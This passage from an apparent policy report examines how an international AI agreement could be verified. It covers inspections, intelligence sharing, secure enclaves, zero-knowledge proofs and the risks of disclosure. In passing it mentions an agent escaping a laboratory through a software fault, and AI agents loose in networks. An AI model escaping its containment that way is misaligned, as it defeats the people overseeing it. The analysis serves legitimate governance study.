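Suppose an Indian informant reports undeclared chips in a building in western China. India could ask for a challenge inspection, which the agreement allows when there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The request would go to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the council approved, China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both India and China would have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to admit more than 20 such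 inspections a year.

This design has two serious problems. First, the council decides by consensus, so China could veto the inspection of its own building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Second, even under that rule, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

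The other problem is that the draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. India's report would therefore go to the government it accuses, perhaps with enough detail to identify the informant. By Carnegie and Carson's logic, India would keep quiet or tell only Washington. The same rule seems to conflict with the promise to protect whistleblowers' identities. The draft grants full access because neither superpower would rely on a body that withheld information from it, but this means a third country could safely report on any state except the two that matter most. Letting the body withhold a report from the state under suspicion would fix part of this, if Washington and Beijing could accept that it might be keeping a secret about them.

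A government that vetoed an inspection to hide cheating would still be taking a risk, because the draft lets members, as a last resort, sabotage or attack a project on "credible evidence" that it is aimed at superintelligence. But a country could then also act on intelligence that inspectors had never tested, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

### Intelligence as one of six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six "layers" for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for months. National intelligence is the sixth layer.

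Three layers are technical. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips do, and related methods such as confidential computing could keep the underlying data private. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things like electricity use, to show whether the owner has accounted for all the work the chips did. The other three layers rely on people. Staff could report violations, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could use informants, hacking and intercepted messages.

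The technical layers could eventually give the most precise answers, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers solve several hard problems. Governments could use the layers that rely on people much sooner. States have long used intelligence and may be able to collect it without anyone's cooperation. But it is more adversarial, third parties have trouble verifying it, and nobody knows how well it would work. An inspection body could make intelligence easier to verify by checking tips on site.

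Intelligence matters most for finding hidden facilities, because taps and sensors can only monitor chips that inspectors have already found. Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, each able in principle to verify compliance alone. This seems too optimistic for the three that rely on people. Suppose whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78 percent. But an engineer too loyal or frightened to use a whistleblower channel will probably also lie in an interview and turn down a foreign spy. If all three depended entirely on the same people's willingness to talk, the chance would still be 40 percent.

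### Hidden data centres and hidden research

The agreement Scher helped draft would also ban research into better algorithms, because such research lets developers build more capable models with the same chips. This research is harder to find than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce the ban. Eight of them, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants and sting operations, are aimed at covert projects. Twelve would apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as existing AI companies, and five to declared chips. The last three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

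| Possible sign | Hidden data centre | Hidden algorithmic project |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thousands, some of which may be missing from sellers' records | Often eight or fewer for early experiments |
| Electricity | More than 10 megawatts for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips | About 10 kilowatts for eight of them, roughly what four kettles use |
| Construction | Substations, cooling equipment and heat that satellites can detect | None, since an ordinary office would do |
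| People | Builders, suppliers and technicians as well as researchers | A few specialists, or almost nobody if AI systems do the work |
| Traces elsewhere | Gaps in the chip register | Papers, notes, odd hiring, or unfamiliar methods in code on monitored chips |

The figure of eight chips comes from a study in which Scher's colleague Peter Barnett examined the innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement lets anyone own as many as 16 such chips without monitoring, so satellite images or a customs inspection could have revealed the project's hardware but nothing illegal. Only someone who knew what the researchers were doing could have reported a violation.

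The researchers would still need many more chips to turn their ideas into a powerful model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so the chips would take about two years to reach the agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A secret group would therefore be tempted to do its final training run in a big monitored data centre, where inspectors could check the code for unpublished methods. This check would not catch a group that also had a hidden data centre.

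Cheating becomes easier to hide over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a secret group managed to keep up that pace for two years, it could train the same model with a ninth of the computing power and hide the hardware in a much smaller building.

Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But AI companies are trying to automate AI research. A project run mostly by AI systems would have fewer employees who might report it, and intelligence agencies would again have to look for chips. This is partly why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest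 challenge.

His paper lists the mechanisms and ranks them by informal judgement, but does not test them. Nobody has tried most of them against a government determined to hide an AI project. The paper makes a strong case that a ban on training large models would be easier to verify than a ban on research.

### Who decides what the inspectors look for?

An inspection body that depends on tips from states will investigate what those states choose to report. Carnegie and Carson accept this objection to their own proposal, writing that states can turn the flow of sensitive information "on and off" and so decide who comes under scrutiny. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop Pakistan, but they kept the information secret.

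Governments may withhold such information for better reasons than favouritism. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A government might hide an ally's secret AI project because it feared exposure would restart a race. Withholding the information would mislead the inspectors whatever the motive, and they could not tell which motive the government had.

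Most of the proposed safeguards protect states from false accusations. The body can check tips against its own records, send inspectors whom both sides accept, and limit how often anyone can demand an inspection. These measures would have helped against the Niger letters, but they don't help when a state never shares an accurate report.

Having several suppliers of intelligence helps more. The United States and China have little reason to conceal each other's projects, so a consortium that includes both is harder to steer than one led by either. This safeguard fails when both want silence, for example because each has a secret project and fears that exposing the other's would expose its own. It also fails when only one of them knows about a project. China might detect a project in a friendly country that American satellites had missed, and say nothing.

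Whistleblowers and commercial satellite images can reach inspectors without a government's permission. The body could also choose some inspections at random, so that no member controlled all of them. But it would still need somebody to tell it where to look, because random visits would rarely find anything. If 500 buildings had enough electricity to hide a data centre and one of them did, ten random inspections a year would have a 2 percent chance of finding it.

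## The cost of disclosure: secrecy and how to limit what is revealed

Inspectors need governments to tell them where to look, but a government that does so may expose an informant, a company's trade secrets, a dangerous test method or an unrepaired weakness. A remedy that limits one of these risks can be useless against another.

### Four kinds of loss

The most familiar risk of sharing intelligence is losing sources and methods. Suppose an informant at a shipping company reports that 4,120 AI chips reached a warehouse on a particular night. If only five employees knew the number, a government that repeats it to the consortium lets the warehouse's owner narrow the suspects to those five. The government may lose the informant for good, and other people will be less willing to inform.

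Companies can lose secrets too. To explain a test result, a developer might have to describe its training data or a method that made its model cheaper to train. A competitor could use that description to save months of work, and anyone who stole the model's weights could run the model without having to train one.

Test details can help people misuse a model. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, an evaluator has to find the questions that bring out its best answers, and those questions would be just as useful to someone who wanted the weapon. Thurnherr adds that research into making models safer also makes them more reliable, so it is often unclear which part is safe to share. A leak may also harm the government that received the details.

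A report can also reveal a weakness. If a laboratory discloses that an agent escaped through a fault in widely used software, attackers will know what to try at every other laboratory that uses it. Unlike the exposure of an informant, this disclosure stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed the fault.

Secrecy about weaknesses can also give a false sense of safety. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) cites Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. This is a good reason to let partners examine the design of a laboratory's defences, though it does not justify publishing an unrepaired vulnerability or an informant's name.

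### Enough to catch cheating, but not enough to help an enemy

States that could verify each other's compliance perfectly would not need to trust each other, yet they rarely agree to try verification. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this with a mathematical model in which one state could secretly arm and another monitors it.

Disclosure must give the monitor a high enough chance of catching violations to deter cheating. But inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn about permitted ones, and about how to attack the base they are inspecting. If they learn too much, the monitor would gain more by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if enough can be disclosed to deter cheating without giving the monitor a reason to break it.

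Verifying an agreement requires more disclosure when cheating would be quick and decisive, or when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary business. States will accept less disclosure when the inspected site holds other secrets. AI presents both problems, because the chips that train a forbidden model can also run a bank's chatbot or help plan a military exercise.

A strong temptation to cheat cannot rule out an agreement by itself, because the inspected state could always accept enough monitoring if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states know each other's payoffs. A real government is less sure what its rival would do with the information, so more trust should raise the amount of monitoring it will accept. Disclosure would then be easier once states had begun to trust each other, which is of little help to states that hope to build trust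 through disclosure.

### A hypothetical agreement on data centres

Suppose two rival states agree not to train models above a certain size. The numbers here are invented. A state that cheats would gain 30 if nobody noticed and lose 20 if the other caught it, so cheating brings no expected gain if the chance of getting caught is at least 60 percent. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each state, so a state will break it if it could gain more than 10 by exploiting what it has learned.

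| What each state discloses | Chance of catching a secret training run | Rival's gain from exploiting the information |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data centres in each region | 20% | 1 |
| Their addresses and monthly electricity use | 45% | 7 |
| The same, plus hourly records of what every chip did | 70% | 16 |
| The same, plus unlimited visits by inspectors | 95% | 30 |

No level of disclosure is acceptable to both states, because deterring cheating requires at least the hourly records, and neither state can safely disclose more than addresses and electricity use. The hourly records would show which data centres do military work and how much computing power the state could redirect in a crisis.

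Now suppose engineers invent a sealed device that reads the hourly records inside the data centre and sends out only a monthly yes or no on whether any training run exceeded the limit. With addresses, electricity figures and this answer, the chance of catching a cheat is 65 percent and the gain from exploiting the information is 8. The minimum is now below the maximum, so the states can make a deal. But if the device secretly transmitted the records, the gain would return to 16 and the agreement would collapse.

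*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a possible step towards such a device. The method would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but they would still have to work out whether that use was permitted.

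### Battleships, missiles and Saddam's palaces

A similar invention helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to destroy their intermediate-range missiles in 1987. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American weapons factories. For the second round, they devised a sensor for the exit of one missile plant. It showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals' objections did more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

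Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction, so countries could check compliance without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany.

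Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating when the site contains other secrets.

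These cases support the argument, but Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to examine. They note that the three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that arming better inspections would have prevented. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) later tested a related theory on all modern armament technologies and found strong support for it.

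Other writers think the main obstacle comes before disclosure, in whether rivals want a deal at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because America's rivals want to overturn the status quo, which puts the two sides' aims in opposition. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides must first be open to a deal. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even enemies can save money by arming less. This is reasonable in general, but they also claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided without the conflict between transparency and security. That seems too strong, because perfect inspections might not have ended Washington's wish to remove Saddam.

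Vaynman has since also looked at domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of her 2026 book, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI and adds that politicians, not engineers, choose the minimum. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three nuclear inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

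Daley also warns that better analysis can make agreement harder. An improved AI system might detect more cheating from the same data, but it might also infer more secrets. Monthly answers that are harmless individually could together show when a laboratory starts its big experiments. Since a rival can store the data and analyse it again with next year's model, a cautious state has to consider what today's disclosures may reveal later.

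### Removing, delaying and dividing information

Sanitising intelligence means rewriting it to keep the finding but hide how the supplier obtained it. The report from the shipping company might become "several thousand chips probably reached the region this spring". This protects the informant if many people could have known that much. But it also makes the report hard to act on, and a recipient cannot tell whether it is based on an eyewitness account or a rumour.

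Hiding the source can also lead recipients to trust a report too little. Early in the Second World War, Britain disguised decrypted German messages as the reports of a spy called Boniface, and some officers discounted them because they had a low opinion of spies.

Delayed release works best for information about weaknesses. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Delay does much less to protect a spy who may stay in place for twenty years, and it defeats the purpose of a warning.

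Governments can also let officials read a document in a guarded room without taking a copy. In 2016 German members of parliament could read drafts of a planned trade agreement between the European Union and the United States this way, without their phones. Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts that May without revealing its source. A reading room makes copying harder but does not prevent other leaks, and a visitor can remember an address or a name. It also makes an AI incident hard to study, because an engineer would need to compare the agent's logs with her own network's logs.

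Finally, a supplier can write different versions of a report for different recipients. A close ally might get the address of a suspicious building, while the other members get only the province. If the wording of each version differs slightly, the supplier may also be able to tell which member leaked a copy. But the versions can reveal more together than any one does alone. If one gives the week of a delivery and another gives the port, someone who obtains both may be able to find the ship. Recipients may also notice that another member knows more than they do, even if originator control forbids them to pass their versions on.

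### Tests that return only a result

A consortium could avoid some of these problems by letting a computer examine the secret and report only the answer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents.

The enclave first proves which software it is running. The developer then sends it an encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single overall score, along with a signed statement that ties the score to fingerprints of that exact model and test. This keeps the model hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer, who therefore cannot train the model to pass them.

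Schnabl and colleagues ran three tests of 500 prompts each on a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1. In the enclave, the model produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. They say the test cost 21.7 times as much in the enclave as on the AI chip, but their price table implies about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches a run on ordinary processors without the enclave. They expect that an enclave on a suitable AI chip would cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

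Both parties must trust the company that made the hardware, in this case Amazon. They could run the test on three companies' enclaves and compare the scores, but then all three enclaves would hold the secrets. If each enclave had an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, an attacker could forge all three scores in only about 1 in 8,000 cases, but there would be a 14 percent chance that at least one enclave could leak the model.

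Rivals would have even more reason to worry about the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices. This would have a 63 percent chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised, but only a 0.1 percent chance if one was, and they acknowledge that one may be enough to steal a model.

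### What exists in 2026 and what is still research

Secure enclaves are already a commercial product. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) lists a Microsoft service that hides users' inputs from the provider and mentions similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running language models in enclaves as increasingly feasible. But in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer enclaves through their ordinary interfaces for using models.

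Zero-knowledge proofs would let a checker confirm that a declared model produced an answer without seeing the model, and no one would have to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of its model, so it cannot swap in another later. It then turns the computation into equations and answers random questions about them that a cheat would almost certainly get wrong. One standard method can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds.

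The main problem is the time it takes to produce proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters takes more than 13 minutes, although anyone can check such proofs within seconds. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. One company claims on its blog to produce proofs for a larger model at 53 tokens a second, but no independent experts have reviewed the claim.

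| Method | What a consortium could learn | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | Which model and software ran | On sale; Ansari expects wider integration to take two or three years |
| Signed test results | That a score came from a particular model and test | Prototype on a small model; Ansari expects five to ten years of research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a computation followed the declared steps | Demonstrated, but too slow for frontier models; Ansari again expects five to ten years |
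| Network taps and sensors | Whether a data centre did undeclared work | Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many such tools were still unbuilt or untested |
| Jointly built security processors | Whether chips obeyed agreed rules | A proposal |

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater agreed on five of the seven he checked. Judging by these ratings, the mechanisms could soon help allies check cooperative companies, but rivals should not yet rely on them. No test of a declared model can reveal a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues' scheme also includes human sources and national intelligence.

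Daley would require any monitoring system to let the inspected state verify what the system collected, kept and sent out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* argues that users of commercial services should likewise be able to inspect each disclosure. One such service, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, reviews confidential material automatically and releases only certain safety signals. China would presumably want the same right to inspect disclosures before it let a sealed device send messages from one of its data centres.

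### Too cheap to build trust, too thin to verify

A government disclosing an accident could name the laboratory, the date and the cause, or it could write only that "an incident occurred at a domestic facility and has been resolved". The second notice is much safer to send, but a partner cannot check it or learn much from it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds the same fault in AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to publish general facts about their training data, such as the approximate number of data points. These facts are too general for someone with access only to the model to verify.

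A partner also learns less about the sender's intentions from the safer notice. Nearly any government would send it, so it would barely change the partner's trust, as with the easily shared item in the earlier example.

Making disclosure safer does not always have this effect. An honest state and a cheating state both fear losing weapon designs, but only the cheating state fears that a monitor will discover a forbidden training run. A device that hides the designs but still detects the run removes the honest state's reason to refuse. In the earlier example, sharing the sensitive item raised trust from 0.40 to 0.64, because 80 percent of cooperative states would share it but only 30 percent of exploitative ones. If 95 percent of cooperative states and 30 percent of exploitative ones would accept the device, accepting it would raise trust from 0.40 to 0.68 and refusing it would lower trust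 to 0.05. A consortium should therefore try to remove the details that would hurt an honest member and keep those that would expose a dishonest one. Sanitising often does the reverse, because governments protect themselves by removing the names, dates and places that a partner would use to check their story.

### Many states' secrets in one place

Capable AI makes a shared store of secrets riskier. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal show that many agents can work together and that their owners may be slow to notice. Neither incident involved a classified network, so they do not show that AI can break into a well-guarded store.

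AI could also make stolen secrets more useful to thieves. In the past, a thief who took ten countries' intelligence needed analysts to read it all and connect, say, a shipment in one file with a name in another. A model could do much of this quickly. Government records can be a valuable target even without AI. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

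Whether a central store is a bad idea depends on the alternative. Suppose ten members each have a 5 percent chance a year of a serious breach. If every member keeps a copy of everything, there is a 40 percent chance a year that a thief gets the whole collection. With a single central copy under the same security, the chance is 5 percent. If better hacking tools tripled the risk of each breach, the figures would be 80 and 15 percent. But if each member kept only its own secrets, no single breach could expose all ten countries.

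The consortium could leave most evidence with the government that collected it. Each member would send the central body a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence, like those that developers publish for zero-knowledge proofs. In a dispute, the member could show the evidence to inspectors, who could confirm that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was made. A thief who broke into the central body would get the fingerprints but not the evidence. However, the fingerprints would not prove that the evidence was true, and a member could still decline to register evidence against its own case.

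The body would still need to store some warnings and inspection results. It could keep them on computers with no internet connection, delete them after an agreed period and require several members to approve access to the most sensitive ones. Following Kerckhoffs, it could also let every member's experts try to break into a copy of the system filled with invented secrets before members shared real ones.

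## Unequal members and conflicting interests

Even if an AI consortium could keep its members' secrets safe, the members would have very different amounts to share. The United States could supply intelligence from around the world and reports from several leading laboratories. A small state would mostly receive warnings, and could stop receiving them if it fell out with the United States.

### What each member could offer

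Only a few states have companies that build frontier models. A duty to report laboratory accidents would therefore fall mainly on the United States and China.

Intelligence services with global reach are also rare, though Britain has them. But Byman points out that even small countries have valuable sources in their own regions. Estonia's service has many Russian speakers and has long focused on Russia. Some American allies have officials in Iran or North Korea, where the United States has little or no direct access.

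Members would also fear different harms. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish between losing control of AI, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and lasting authoritarian rule. They judge that an American government project to dominate AI would carry a low risk of misuse but a high risk of the other three. A government worried mainly about terrorists might therefore welcome a project that a government worried about war would want to stop.

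| Member | What it could offer | What it would want | Why it might hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reports on leading laboratories; global intelligence | Support for its export controls; news of what its companies' agents do abroad | Fear of losing its lead |
| China | Reports on its own laboratories; intelligence that others lack | Equal status and a say in what counts as a threat | Fear of exposing weaknesses to a government that restricts its access to chips |
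| United Kingdom | Experienced testers; global intelligence | Early access to American models | Fear of offending Washington, or of how Washington might use its intelligence |
| Netherlands, which has no frontier developer | Intelligence on Russia; a key place in the chip supply chain | Warnings and test results it could not produce alone | Doubts about American politics |

Official statements partly support this picture. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) lists exporting American AI, strengthening export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies among the aims of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead. An administration with these aims would probably want to decide item by item what to share.

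That month Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, which commits China to very little. Zelikow and colleagues reported in 2024 that China was among those pressing to move the international scientific panel on AI safety into the United Nations, where American allies make up a smaller share of the members.

In October 2026, Britain promised regular exchanges with Canada, but its institute still depends on American companies for access to unreleased models. The Dutch government has been more open about its worries. NCTV's *Evolving world order reaffirms importance of a resilient Netherlands* (2025) summarises an official threat assessment that concluded Europe needs to fend for itself more.

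Scott and Pan report that allies fear the United States could shut down their AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. A state that relied on the United States for both its AI and its warnings about AI could be pressured through either one. The United States has already used intelligence to put pressure on its partners.

### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

In July 1984 New Zealanders elected a government under David Lange that closed the country's ports to any ship not confirmed to be free of nuclear weapons and nuclear engines. The US Navy never confirmed or denied that a ship carried nuclear weapons. In early 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, and the United States responded by cancelling joint exercises and sharing less intelligence with New Zealand.

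Filer (2019), in *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*, describes a large reduction in intelligence sharing, drawing partly on a draft history by the first director of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB. Cronic's claim in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* that sharing ceased seems too strong. The NSA reportedly asked the other Five Eyes members to remove American content from what they sent to New Zealand. Some people in Washington wanted a complete break, but the NSA's director argued against damaging the five-country arrangements. New Zealand kept sharing what it collected, and one of its stations intercepted 165,174 messages in 1985–86.

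New Zealand mattered little to the American military, but according to Cronic, officials mainly feared that more valuable allies would copy its policy. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* quotes a speaker who says the cut-off sent a signal to Australia and Japan.

An American document from 1985, quoted in Newshub's *CIA documents* (2017), said the cuts would last until New Zealand changed its policy. New Zealand never did, but CSIS's *The U.S.-New Zealand Partnership* reports that relations began to improve after the country sent troops to Afghanistan in 2001. A leaked American cable, reported by RNZ (2010), said full intelligence relations resumed on 29 August 2009, more than 24 years after the cuts.

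The pressure therefore failed against New Zealand, although it may have discouraged others. It also gave New Zealand a reason to rely less on its allies. The government gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1989 the agency opened a station to intercept satellite communications, partly for this reason. Neither side seems to have thought the other hostile. Lange insisted that his policy was not anti-American, and Washington still called New Zealand a friend. But New Zealand had learned that its access to intelligence depended on its policy on ships.

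### The pause in Ukraine

The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, after an angry meeting between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy at the White House. A Ukrainian official told Sky News that all sharing had stopped (Bruton, 2025, *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*). The Daily Herald reported that American officials did not specify when the restrictions began or what they covered.

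CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 5 March and said Trump wanted to know that Zelenskyy was serious about peace. *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025) quotes the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, as saying that Trump would consider lifting the pause if negotiators proposed "confidence building measures". Exchanging information is normally one of those measures, but Waltz wanted to see some before it resumed.

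On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, provided that Russia accepted it too. The President of Ukraine's *Joint Statement of Ukrainian and American delegations following their meeting in Jeddah* (2025) committed the United States to lift the pause in intelligence sharing immediately. Pressure had apparently worked on Ukraine within a week, though it had failed on New Zealand for decades. But the United States had also paused military aid, so it is hard to say how much the loss of intelligence mattered.

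That November, Washington threatened to cut intelligence and weapons again unless Ukraine agreed to the framework of a 28-point peace plan, according to two unnamed people cited in Cyprus Mail's *US threatens to cut intel, weapons to press Ukraine into peace deal* (2025). A government that gives in to a threat has reason to expect another, because it has shown that the threat works.

Ukraine also turned to other suppliers. In January 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France was providing two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, according to Internazionale's *Macron says France now providing two thirds of intelligence to Ukraine* (2026). The figure is doubtful. Zelenskyy's chief of staff, Kyrylo Budanov, had said in December that Ukraine still depended critically on American satellite images and early warnings, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT*. The Kyiv Independent's *France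 replaces US as main intelligence provider to Kyiv, Macron says* notes that only the United States can warn Ukraine of ballistic missile launches. If only American institutes could test the most dangerous AI models, members of an AI consortium could depend on them in the same way.

### What European services held back

Allies can also restrict sharing with the United States. Britain had for years helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the crews could be arrested. In September 2025 the American military began blowing up such boats. Britain soon stopped sending intelligence about them because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to unnamed sources cited in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). By the time of that report in November, the strikes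 had killed 76 people and the restriction had been in place for more than a month.

A British spokesperson declined to comment on intelligence and called the United States Britain's closest ally, according to the Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025). Since Britain does not discuss such decisions, the public may never learn when this one ends. Canada also set limits, telling Washington not to use its intelligence to choose targets for deadly strikes while it continued to work with the Coast Guard.

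The Dutch restrictions were less specific. Dutch services were still sharing intelligence with the Americans in April 2025, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025), but by October the heads of the civilian and military services said publicly that they were sharing less. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* links their caution to what they called Trump's increasingly autocratic course. Two Democratic members of Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), asked the American intelligence director for an explanation in a letter. They wrote that the cuts included some intelligence on Russia, and quoted the civilian service's head on the need to watch for "the politicization of our intelligence and the violation of human rights".

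As far as outsiders can tell, the British restriction did comparatively little damage to trust. It covered one subject, and Washington could end it by changing how it used the intelligence. The Dutch services objected to the direction of American politics, so no single American decision would obviously satisfy them. They also moved closer to European partners, and officers who have built those relationships may not return to their old habits.

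Britain's problem would arise in an AI consortium whenever a member reported a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let members attack a dangerous project as a last resort, so a government that reported its location could share responsibility for any deaths. That government might stay silent unless it could limit how recipients used its report.

### Free riding and relative gains

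After New Zealand turned away the *Buchanan*, the American congressman Guy Molinari complained that it wanted "all the benefits of the alliance without sharing in any of the risks". Economists call this free riding. Suppose ten states, including the United States, need a laboratory that would cost 12 a year and be worth 3 to each of them. It is worth building because the total benefit is 30, but no state would pay for it alone. If it were worth 15 to the United States, the United States would build it anyway, and the other nine would have little reason to contribute.

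A supplier of intelligence can exclude members that do not contribute, which discourages free riding but makes those members more dependent. Exclusion can also hurt the supplier. If a small country never hears about a flaw in its hospital computers, an attacker could use those computers to reach everyone else.

Rivals also face the problem of relative gains, meaning that each cares how much the other benefits. Suppose a shared method for testing models would be worth 4 points to the United States and 7 to China. If the United States counts each point China gains as a loss of 0.8 to itself, the deal is worth 4 − 0.8 × 7, or −1.6, and the United States will refuse. If an ally gained the same 7 points and the United States counted each as a loss of only 0.1, the deal would be worth 3.3.

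The two rivals could still agree by combining exchanges. Suppose Chinese reports on stolen American models would be worth 5 to the United States and 2 to China. If China feels the same way about American gains, it would refuse to send the reports without something in return. But if the two states exchange the reports for the testing method, each gains 9 and counts the other's gain as a loss of 7.2, so both come out 1.8 ahead. No combination would work if each state counted the other's gain as an equal loss to itself. Few governments would count a rival's gain that way if an AI agent were loose in both countries' power grids, so rivals could sensibly begin by sharing warnings about common dangers.

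### Rules for unequal members

A consortium could require every member, at a minimum, to answer alerts at any hour, protect the information it received, and tell another member within 72 hours if it found a dangerous AI agent in that member's networks. A small state could afford these duties, and they would give it a right to warnings that did not depend on American goodwill. They would still weigh more on the countries with the leading laboratories, which would have many more embarrassing incidents to report. Washington might accept this in return for hearing sooner what American agents had done abroad.

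Beyond the minimum duties, members could exchange what each does best. Byman notes that the United States gives South Korea signals intelligence in return for intelligence from human sources. The Netherlands might trade what it knows about Russian hackers for American test results. Such bargains suit states that have something rare to offer. Kenya belongs to the network of AI institutes but might have little that the United States wants, so it would need the minimum duties more than the Netherlands would.

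Several members' institutes could also pool their testing capacity in a joint laboratory that they fund and staff together. Each would then have people who had seen the tests, and no single government could withhold the results. Scott and Pan suggest, less ambitiously, that the United States and Britain share their evaluation results with other countries. A joint laboratory would still need access to unreleased models, so the founding agreement would have to oblige members to get that access from their companies. Otherwise Washington could stop the laboratory's work by asking American developers not to cooperate.

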